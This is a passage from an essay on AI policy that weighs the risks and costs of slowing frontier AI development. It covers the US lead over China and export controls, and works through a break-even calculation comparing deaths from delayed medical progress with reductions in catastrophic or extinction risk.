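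A slowdown could also hand the lead to someone less careful. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies halved their pace for a year and Chinese companies did not, the lead would shrink by six months. The loss might be smaller, because followers learn partly by copying the leaders and would have less to copy. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls and better security for model weights. These measures address competition from China better than they address open-weight models already in circulation, which a slowdown at the frontier cannot recall.

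Finally, developers may use a slowdown to find better training methods and then advance all at once when the limit ends. A slowdown is therefore much more useful if companies have to meet safety conditions before continuing than if they only have to wait for a set date.

Much of the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose that faster AI progress would save a million lives a year through better medicine, so a three-month delay would lead to 250,000 more deaths. If the danger is a disaster that kills 10 million people, the delay has to lower its probability by 2.5 percentage points to break even, which is a large reduction for such a short delay. If the danger is the death of all 8 billion people alive, a reduction of about one in 32,000 is enough. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people who take extinction seriously will find a short delay easy to justify,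 while those who don't will see 250,000 deaths and no evidence of a benefit.
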